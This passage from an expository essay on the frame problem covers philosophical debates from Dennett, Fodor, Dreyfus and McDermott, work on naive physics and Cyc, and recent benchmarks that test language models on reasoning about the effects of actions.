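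Even Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, who defended the logical approach, expected successful AI systems to combine several techniques.

None of these replies defends the condition in step 5, that a large share of everyday inferences are deductions. The logicists' best replies support a weaker claim, that deduction is useful once somebody has chosen a model and some assumptions. If so, testing axioms by what they entail is not enough. A program could have a correct set of axioms about cups and still be unable to decide what probably happened to the soda. This part of McDermott's argument does not depend on the shooting problem, so solving that problem does not refute it.

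### Dennett's robots

In 1978, Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they remain roughly true. He later acknowledged that he had borrowed the name "frame problem" for something wider than the technical problem. He thought AI had uncovered a deep question about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes the story Dennett used in 1987 to explain it.

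A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this information, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

In Dennett's story, the designers then build R1D1, which works out the implications of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The designers decide that their robot must learn to ignore irrelevant implications. The next model, R2D1, sits outside the room until the bomb goes off, busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant.

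The methods in the earlier sections can deal with much of this. R1 fails to derive an indirect effect, which it could derive from a causal law that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. R1D1 reasons forward from the action to everything that follows, whereas a program that uses regression would start from the goal, an undamaged battery. If the axioms state that an exploding bomb destroys a battery in the same place, the program has to derive where the bomb will be after the wagon moves. It never reasons about the colour of the walls, because no axiom connects the walls with the battery.

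This works because whoever wrote the axioms has decided what can affect a battery. Gryz changes the story so that the temperature outside is −100 °C, which would freeze the bomb and make it safe to pull the wagon out. The program can take this into account only if somebody has written an axiom that extreme cold disables bombs. We could add this axiom, along with 1,000 others for other ways a bomb might fail to explode. Regression would then have to consider each of them, like the driver with 1,000 things to check before starting the car.

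### When to stop thinking

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the philosophers' version of the frame problem with the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the room temperature or the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, it also has to update its belief about where the spoon is. Checking every belief after each action would take far too long if the robot had as many beliefs as a person. A program that follows the "sleeping dog" strategy and updates only the cup's location may miss that the spoon has moved.

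Besides computing the changes quickly, the robot needs some way to determine that it has finished revising its beliefs, because only then can it safely assume that everything else is unchanged. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Fodor argued that we cannot specify in advance which beliefs are relevant, so a system cannot simply be limited to considering those. He compared the task with testing a scientific theory, where evidence may come from any subject. His purest example was reasoning by analogy, which uses information from one subject to understand another that had seemed unrelated. He called such processes informationally unencapsulated, meaning they can draw on information from any source. If anything might be relevant, a fixed list of beliefs to check will sometimes leave out one that matters. Fodor concluded that this was a fundamental barrier to explaining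 in computational terms how people form beliefs.

A program does not necessarily have to examine everything it has stored. With an index, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But, as the encyclopedia points out, somebody has already typed in those two words. An index does not explain how a mind could discover that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its problem.

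Hayes replied that Fodor had changed the subject, writing that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Hayes was right that Fodor's problem was different from the one he and McCarthy had posed in 1969, since a few general rules of inertia can solve theirs even if nobody can explain how people find relevant facts. But his reply only addresses what to call Fodor's problem, not Fodor's argument that no list of relevant beliefs can be fixed in advance.

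Confusing the problems can also make the technical solutions seem less successful than they are. Gryz doubted that researchers had more or less solved the frame problem, and asked where the thinking machines were if the problem no longer prevented researchers from building them. This is a fair question about relevance, but it is not evidence against successor state axioms or the frame default, which were never meant to produce a thinking machine on their own.

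McDermott defended AI in a 1987 essay subtitled "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He pointed out that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player has all the information needed to work out the consequences of a move, but still misses some of them. A robot therefore does not have to prove that it has updated every belief before it acts. It can stop early and correct its mistakes later.

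McDermott's reply answers the demand for certainty, since people don't meet that standard either. Fodor replied that it leaves open when to stop considering what might be relevant. A person who takes a cup from a cupboard may overlook a spoon, but will not spend an hour thinking about the colour of the walls. The fact that people make mistakes does not explain how they mostly consider the right things. McDermott's reply makes the problem easier, because a method for finding relevant beliefs only has to be reasonably good, but the reply does not provide such a method.

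Some questions about relevance have formal answers. In one of Gryz's examples, Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a variety of German. Its speakers are normally born in Pennsylvania, but German speakers are normally not born in the United States. Default logic gives one extension in which Hermann was born in the United States and another in which he was not. Gryz attributed this conflict to the difficulty of codifying relevance in logic. But we can get the expected answer by giving priority to the rule about the smaller group, as McCarthy did with canaries. Somebody still has to supply the priority or a rule for calculating it.

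### The regress of contexts

We could also try to write rules for relevance. Which consequences matter depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, while if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. We could therefore give the robot a different list of relevant facts for each context.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, objected that the robot would first have to recognise the context. To do that, it has to pick out the relevant features of its surroundings, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Gryz gives the example of two dots in a picture, which we can recognise as eyes only if we already see the picture as a face. If every context needs another to interpret it, the robot would need an endless series of rules.

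AI researchers could reply that the regress stops. A robot built only to make tea needs only one context, which its designers can choose. Critics answer that this is why AI succeeded in narrow domains such as chess, where the designers know in advance what could be relevant. People cope with an open-ended range of situations for which nobody has listed the contexts.

The regress is a serious problem if the program can select each rule only by consulting another rule. It would stop if the machine were built to respond to some features directly. Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress in roughly this way, by relying more on bodily skills and familiarity with their surroundings than on stored facts. In his view, the frame problem came from a mistaken model of the mind and would disappear once that model was abandoned. Gryz compares the problem to the phases of Venus, which puzzled astronomers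 until they stopped putting the Earth at the centre.

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks of MIT began building robots that reacted to their surroundings without a detailed internal description of the world. Dreyfus approved of the direction but thought these robots avoided the problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of the environment. He preferred a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which past experience shapes the patterns of brain activity that classify possible responses. Dreyfus argued that when a situation calls for a less familiar response, people's familiarity with how things behave lets them step back and work out what is relevant. According to the encyclopedia, he did not explain how they do this, so his alternative had the same gap as the theories he criticised.

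### Fridgeons

Fodor also questioned the usual justification for the law of inertia, which is that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He argued that this depends on which properties we count. He defined a particle as a fridgeon at a given time if his fridge is switched on at that time. Whenever he turns the fridge on or off, every particle in the universe gains or loses this property, so if we count fridgeons, an ordinary action changes an astronomical number of facts.

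Murray Shanahan pointed out that logic has no difficulty representing this. In the situation calculus, for example, one definition is enough:

Fridgeon(x,s) ↔ Particle(x) ∧ On(Fridge,s)

We need an effect axiom for switching the fridge on, another for switching it off, and the usual inertia for On. The definition then determines which particles are fridgeons in every situation. If somebody paints a table, the fridge stays on, so all the fridgeons remain fridgeons. Switching the fridge on or off changes an enormous number of facts, but they follow such a simple pattern that their description is short.

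Shanahan's reply answers the charge that fridgeons would defeat the technical solutions, but not Fodor's other question of why we should apply inertia to some predicates and not to others. The encyclopedia compares this question with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" so that it is true only of green things before a certain time and only of blue things afterwards. We can adapt his example to show that the choice of predicates affects what a program predicts.

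"Grue" means green before noon and blue from noon on, so a block that is green at one minute to noon is also grue. If we apply inertia to "green", the block will still be green at noon. If we apply it to "grue", the block will still be grue at noon, and therefore blue. If we apply inertia as a default to both predicates, the defaults conflict, and nothing in the logic favors one over the other.

Gryz replied to Fodor that ordinary properties can cause the same trouble. The locations of elementary particles change even more often than their status as fridgeons, and we ignore both because neither matters to what we do. He suggested that choosing predicates might therefore be the problem of relevance again. This seems right for fridgeons, which we can leave out of a theory about tea or wagons. It is less convincing for "grue", because a robot that paints blocks cannot ignore colour and still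 has to treat "green" as the property that persists. In practice, the person who writes the axioms makes this choice, usually without considering alternatives to the ordinary colour words.

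## Writing axioms for everyday situations

Patrick Hayes thought that choosing the right concepts was one of the hardest parts of writing axioms. In 1978, nine years after he and McCarthy posed the frame problem, he proposed to tackle this on a large scale. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a formal theory of everything that people know about the physical world without having studied physics. (He published a substantially different version in 1985.)

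*The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis 1998) describes four criteria that Hayes set for the theory. It had to cover the whole range of everyday physical phenomena, in reasonable detail and in a single formal framework. It also had to be dense, with many facts about each concept. If the only axiom about support were that two objects never support each other, "supports" could just as well mean "is taller than", which also satisfies the axiom. Each further fact about support rules out more of these unwanted interpretations.

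Hayes expected the concepts to form clusters, such as liquids, support, or inside and outside, with many axioms connecting the concepts in each cluster. A committee would divide up the clusters and meet from time to time to fit the results together. Hayes thought a good cluster was easy to recognise, because "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down". Davis, who has written many of the published axioms about everyday physics, had never had this experience. He found the work slow and delicate, because he could easily introduce contradictions, gaps and unintended consequences.

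Hayes wanted to postpone all programming until the theory was largely complete, because he thought the small compromises people make to get a program running could damage the axioms. McDermott later attacked this plan in his critique of logic. Hayes left open how a program would store or use the knowledge, though many readers assumed he wanted to give the finished theory to a theorem prover. Davis compares the theory to a formal definition of a programming language, which determines what a correct compiler must produce. The compiler's own code doesn't have to look like the definition.

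### What the axioms could prove

Later researchers mostly worked on microworlds instead of one large theory. Each microworld covers a small range of phenomena, and its axioms have to be strong enough to justify particular everyday conclusions. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, gives these examples:

- If water flows into a closed bathtub, the tub eventually overflows.
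- A blade that starts outside an object cannot carve a cavity that lies entirely inside it.
- If somebody tilts a cup of water far enough over an open pail, some of the water pours into the pail.
- Somebody can move a collection of small objects by loading them into a box and carrying the box upright.

Hayes analysed the bathtub, and Davis analysed the other three.

Axioms can have an advantage over simulation in such cases. Suppose a closed can is half full of sand and somebody shakes it. A physics simulator needs the exact shape and position of every grain and the exact motion of the can, and it has to compute every collision to determine that the sand stays inside. In logic, we can prove this from the fact that the can is closed, without any information about the grains.

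The axioms still have to exclude absurd possibilities. When a child knocks over a tower of blocks, we can leave out how the blocks collide on the way down, but we need axioms that prevent them from turning into hummingbirds or visiting Hawaii before they land, as Davis puts it. We also have to assume that nothing outside the description, such as a meteor or a SWAT team, interferes.

A longer example from the survey shows how much detail these proofs require. A biology textbook explains that a lake may split in two when its water level falls, separating the animals in it into two populations. Davis wrote eight premises from which it should follow that fish from the two populations never come into contact. They contain the following information:

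- At some time after the split, every fish in population 1 is in lake 1, and every fish in population 2 is in lake 2.
- Both lakes continue to exist, and two different lakes never touch.
- A fish is always in some lake.
- Fish and lakes move continuously.

To get from one lake to the other, a fish would have to pass through a place in neither lake. The premises rule this out, so each fish stays in its own lake.

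The proof also needs general axioms about space and motion, which Davis left out. He called the premise that a fish is always in a lake "something of a cheat", because the real rule is that a fish out of water soon dies. The textbook's argument also covers later generations, and many fish breed without touching each other, by laying eggs. Davis estimated that an adequate version would be four or five times as long.

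The solutions to the frame problem help less with theories like these than with theories of blocks and switches. Davis accepts that they work when a theory of change has a highly regular structure. But if the causal axioms do not have a standard form, whoever is building the theory has to go back to writing frame axioms by hand.

### Cracking an egg

Davis also posed a well-known test problem for hand-written axioms. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall into the bowl. The axioms should entail this outcome and give sensible answers about variants, such as what happens if the cook moves the egg very slowly, if the bowl is made of paper or is upside down, or if the egg is hard-boiled.

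Lifschitz, Murray Shanahan and Leora Morgenstern each published a formal solution. Morgenstern called hers mid-sized because it was larger than theories of puzzles such as the Yale shooting problem but much smaller than a general database of common sense.

To see why the variants are difficult, we can start with an obvious effect axiom:

Egg(x) ∧ Bowl(y) → Holds(Cracked(x), do(Hit(x,y),s))

This implies that an egg cracks when the cook hits it against a paper bowl. We could treat the paper as an obstacle that prevents the egg from cracking, as in the methods for the qualification problem. This works well enough if nothing happens to the egg.

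If the bowl is upside down, however, the egg still cracks, but its contents run down the outside of the bowl onto the table. A rule about obstacles would only stop us from concluding that the contents end up in the bowl. To conclude where they go instead, we need axioms about liquids, surfaces and which way is down. For the hard-boiled egg, we also have to distinguish liquid contents from solid ones. An author who wants to cover all the variants therefore has to write axioms for much of naive physics.

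Davis thought the best test of whether a program understood a procedure was to ask about variants of it, because a programmer could store an explanation of the original. In one of his examples, a gardener protects a plant from the wind by tying it to a stake with string. What happens if the gardener ties the string only to the plant, uses a cobweb instead, or makes the stake out of string too? In 1998, Davis wrote that as far as he knew, nobody could automate these inferences or represent the knowledge behind them, and he did not expect this to change soon.

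### Cyc and the state of the field

The best-known attempt to write down common sense by hand is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Over the next decades, his staff entered millions of statements in a logical language. They divided the statements into smaller theories for different contexts, and these theories may contradict one another. This avoids the danger Carl Hewitt had pointed out, that a contradiction in one large theory lets us prove anything. But something then has to select the right context for each question. Lenat's company, Cycorp, kept most of Cyc private, and there have been few independent tests of it. We can't tell from the number of statements how many everyday questions Cyc can answer.

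Davis and Marcus's *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* described progress on common-sense reasoning as "frustratingly slow" on the whole. Davis's 2017 survey gives a similar assessment of logic-based work. It found that time was the only area in which representing knowledge was close to a solved problem. Researchers had done considerable work on space, physics and people's everyday understanding of other minds, but much remained unknown. They knew little about how to represent common-sense knowledge of biology, social institutions or language.

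The situation calculus and the event calculus deal with time. Researchers therefore had good notations for describing the order of events and what they change, but far fewer facts to write in them. Davis found the logical work on physics "somewhat scattershot", with no common framework, and thought that much of the work on space answered mathematical questions with little relevance to common sense. Most successful AI applications avoided common-sense knowledge entirely.

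Some areas also raised new logical problems. Suppose we want to write axioms about what Anna believes. If we assume that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, we give her powers of deduction that no person or computer could have. If we assume nothing about her reasoning, she might believe that Paris is in France and London is in England without believing that London is in England and Paris is in France. If we let her draw some conclusions but not others, she will at some point have to miss an obvious one, because long deductions consist of small steps. Davis considered none of these options satisfactory.

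### Elaboration tolerance

McCarthy wanted axioms that people could extend without rewriting. He called this property elaboration tolerance, and in 1998 he illustrated it with variants of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank of a river. In one variant, only one missionary and one cannibal can row. In another, missionaries can convert cannibals. The difficulty of adding each variant depends on how we wrote the axioms for the original puzzle.

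One way is to name the six people M1, M2, M3, C1, C2 and C3. The action Cross(x,y) takes x and y across the river together, and Cross(x,x) takes x alone. Permanent facts such as Missionary(M1) and Cannibal(C1) state who belongs to which group. As in McCarthy's treatment of the qualification problem, a crossing succeeds unless something prevents it. If only M1 and C1 can row, we add a single sentence:

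x ≠ M1 ∧ x ≠ C1 ∧ y ≠ M1 ∧ y ≠ C1 → Prevents(NoRower, Cross(x,y), s)

The program then no longer implies that M2 and M3 can cross together, and we don't have to change any of the old axioms. The puzzle still has a solution, but the shortest one now takes 13 steps instead of 11, according to *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025).

Conversion forces us to rewrite the theory. We would like to add the effect axiom

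Holds(Missionary(x), do(Convert(x),s))

The fact Cannibal(C1) has no situation argument, so C1 remains a cannibal forever. The advice taker had the same problem with at(I,desk). To let this change, we have to turn Missionary and Cannibal into fluents and then rewrite every axiom that mentions them, including the one that compares their numbers on each bank.

We could have written the original puzzle by recording only how many missionaries and how many cannibals are on each bank. Adding conversion would then take only one new action, which increases the number of missionaries on a bank by one and reduces the number of cannibals there by one. But for the variant about rowing, we would have to count rowers and non-rowers separately and change every axiom about crossing, because we cannot tell from these numbers whether M1 is on the bank.

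| Variant | If we named the people | If we counted the people |
|---|---|---|
| Only M1 and C1 can row | Add one sentence | Rewrite the theory |
| Missionaries can convert cannibals | Rewrite the theory | Add one action |

If we had named the people and treated being a missionary as a fluent, we could have added both variants without a rewrite. But we would have had to foresee that a cannibal might become a missionary. McCarthy's other variants include an island in the river, a missionary who can walk on water, and a boat that leaks when two people are in it. A good notation makes it easy to add a fact if the theory already makes the necessary distinctions, but the author still has to decide which distinctions to make.

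### Getting the knowledge from text

Language models offer another source of common-sense knowledge. They learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so nobody has to write frame axioms or axioms about eggs or boats. But we can still test whether a model correctly answers questions about what an action changes, what it leaves unchanged and when it is possible.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) does this with eight domains from planning competitions, such as stacking blocks and delivering crates. The model receives a description of the domain in English, an initial state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions. The question may be which properties of an object are true after the actions, or which action was the first impossible one. Handa and colleagues generated the questions from states and possible actions that they computed with an answer set solver.

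On questions that required more than "true" or "false", GPT-4o answered 60% correctly after one action and 57% after 19. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22% to 12%, but training it on similar questions raised its scores to 61% and 48%. GPT-4o scored particularly low on questions about which actions were possible, with 27% after one action and 42% after 19.

The models' scores on the direct effects of actions remained stable as the sequences grew longer, but the models did worse on facts that no action can change, such as which locations have a path between them. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlook these facts in a long sequence because no action mentions them. Such facts are the easiest to handle in a logical theory, because we can write them without a situation argument and so don't need inertia to preserve them.

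Handa and colleagues then added indirect effects to some of the descriptions. For example, a block is clear if no block is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can make the block beneath it clear, which can make that block stable. Some of these chains were four levels deep.

On free-answer questions about these domains, GPT-4o got nothing right, and o1-preview, a model designed for reasoning, scored 18.4%. The published standard errors imply a small sample, with o1-preview answering 7 of 38 questions correctly. On true-or-false questions after 19 actions, GPT-4o scored 57%, close to chance, and o1-preview scored 71%.

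GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects, although the question explained them. The original domains are public, and Handa and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had learned the actions' usual effects during training and relied on these instead of the new rules. Stronger models have since replaced both GPT-4o and o1-preview, so these scores show what models could do in 2024.

### Updating the state one action at a time

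Wu and Liu (2025) found in *ProRAC* that some answers in ActionReasoningBench were wrong. They corrected the errors they identified but lacked the resources to check every question, so the scores remain somewhat uncertain.

Their own method makes a language model work rather like STRIPS. The model first extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text. For each action, a separate call to the model checks the preconditions and writes out the whole new state. The model then compares the final state with the question. Someone still has to describe each action's preconditions and effects, but can do so in English.

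This often helped. In one domain, GPT-4o's score on the effects of actions rose from 45.5% with a plain prompt to 91.3%. But in a domain where the initial state lists every connection between locations, its score on describing the complete state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu thought these long lists made it harder for the model to find and update the relevant facts.

They also related the models' errors to the three classic problems:

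- **Frame problem:** The model changes the state of an object that the action does not affect, or fails to change the state of one that it does affect.
- **Ramification problem:** After moving a block from the top of another block to the table, the model does not conclude that the lower block is now clear.
- **Qualification problem:** The model does not recognise that an action's preconditions are satisfied, or it adds preconditions of its own.

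The comparison is loose because these errors come from applying the rules incorrectly, whereas the original problems were about which rules to write. A sound theorem prover with the right axioms would not make such errors. McCarthy's qualification problem was about preconditions that nobody could finish listing, but here the prompt listed them all. Failing to record a direct effect is not an example of the frame problem either.

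### A model that writes the axioms

Ishay and Lee used a language model to write the axioms and a solver to reason with them. The model names the objects and fluents, writes the relevant facts in English, and translates them into the action language BC+. It then revises the program when the solver reports errors or gives unexpected answers. They tested this method on the missionaries puzzle and 16 of McCarthy's variants, with o1-preview as the language model.

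| Method | Puzzles solved without human corrections, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (May 2024) | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (May 2024) | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 (May 2024) | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4 writing Python programs (May 2024) | 5 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 7 |
| o1-preview writing BC+ programs | 7 |

Without human help, o1-preview therefore solved no more puzzles by writing BC+ programs than by answering directly. But people could repair the programs, and after an average of 3.1 corrections each, the other ten programs also gave correct answers. By contrast, Ishay and Lee pointed out ChatGPT-4's mistakes 50 times without success. When o1-preview answered directly, it also wrongly concluded that five of the solvable puzzles had no solution.

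Ishay and Lee also tested 13 other puzzles, such as versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Across all 30 programs, they found 25 faults in the rules. In 12 cases the model had left out a necessary rule, and in five it had added a restriction that was not in the puzzle. For the variant in which only one missionary and one cannibal can row, it added a rule that these two could not be in the boat together.

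A human author can make the same mistakes. A program with a missing rule may still be consistent, in which case the solver reports no error. To catch such mistakes, the model wrote simple test questions, checked the solver's answers and revised the programs. The revisions raised the number of programs that gave correct answers from 5 to 15 out of 30.

The model wrote a new program for each variant instead of adding a sentence to an old one, so the experiment does not quite test elaboration tolerance in McCarthy's sense. If a model can rewrite a theory in a few minutes, it matters less whether the theory was easy to extend. But somebody then has to check the whole theory again, whereas adding a sentence leaves the old axioms unchanged.

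### Notes that go out of date

More recently, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied small language models that carry out actions themselves in a simulated file system. The model had to move all unlocked log files to an archive without touching a locked file. From time to time, it received a message that a background job had toggled the lock on a particular file. The message didn't include whether the file was now locked, but the model could work this out from the history, which was always in the prompt.

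In the situation calculus, one successor state axiom is enough to keep track of the locks:

Locked(f,do(a,s)) ↔ a = Lock(f) ∨ (a = Toggle(f) ∧ ¬Locked(f,s)) ∨ (Locked(f,s) ∧ a ≠ Toggle(f) ∧ a ≠ Unlock(f))

The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning before each command. The share of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file that involved a locked one fell from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

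Keeping the model's earlier notes in the prompt reduced mistakes when the notes were correct but increased them when the notes were outdated. When a note correctly listed a file as locked, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 3 of 75 cases, compared with 19 without the note. When a note listed a file as unlocked but a later toggle had locked it, the model moved the file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes and 10 without them, if it didn't reason first.

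Derived formulas in STRIPS could go out of date in the same way, but STRIPS kept a record of what each one depended on. The language model has no such record, so it has to work out again whether its note is still true. Even when allowed to reason first, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In a separate run, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence cut such errors from 26 to 13.

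Both models are small, so these error rates may not apply to the largest current models.

### Facts that the question leaves out

All these tests give the model the rules it needs or the history from which to work out the answer, so they do not test whether it can find relevant knowledge by itself. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, came closer to testing this. The prompt lists ten facts about a city, such as train delays, mimosas in flower and a building that could collapse, and the model has to pick those that matter for a trip to the library. Several commercial models scored consistently well on a scale that Oka devised. But they had only ten facts to choose from, whereas Fodor asked how a mind finds relevant facts among everything it believes.

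In early 2026, people online discussed whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the question leaves that fact out. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a distance of 100 metres. In 20 attempts with no further instructions, the model never recommended driving.

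Jo then tried several ways to improve the answers. Telling the model to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When the prompt also required it to describe the situation and the task before answering, 17 of 20 answers were correct. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. When the prompt instead gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, only 6 of 20 answers were correct.

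When the model answered the bare question wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. This suggests that it already had the necessary knowledge but had not applied it, although the follow-up question gave a strong hint. Jo presents this as a case of the frame problem, but in logic-based AI it is closer to the qualification problem, because the question leaves out a precondition for washing the car. Instructing the model to state the purpose of the trip first was usually enough to get the right answer, without anyone adding the missing axiom. Jo tested only one model on one question, so we don't know how often the same instruction would work for other unstated preconditions.
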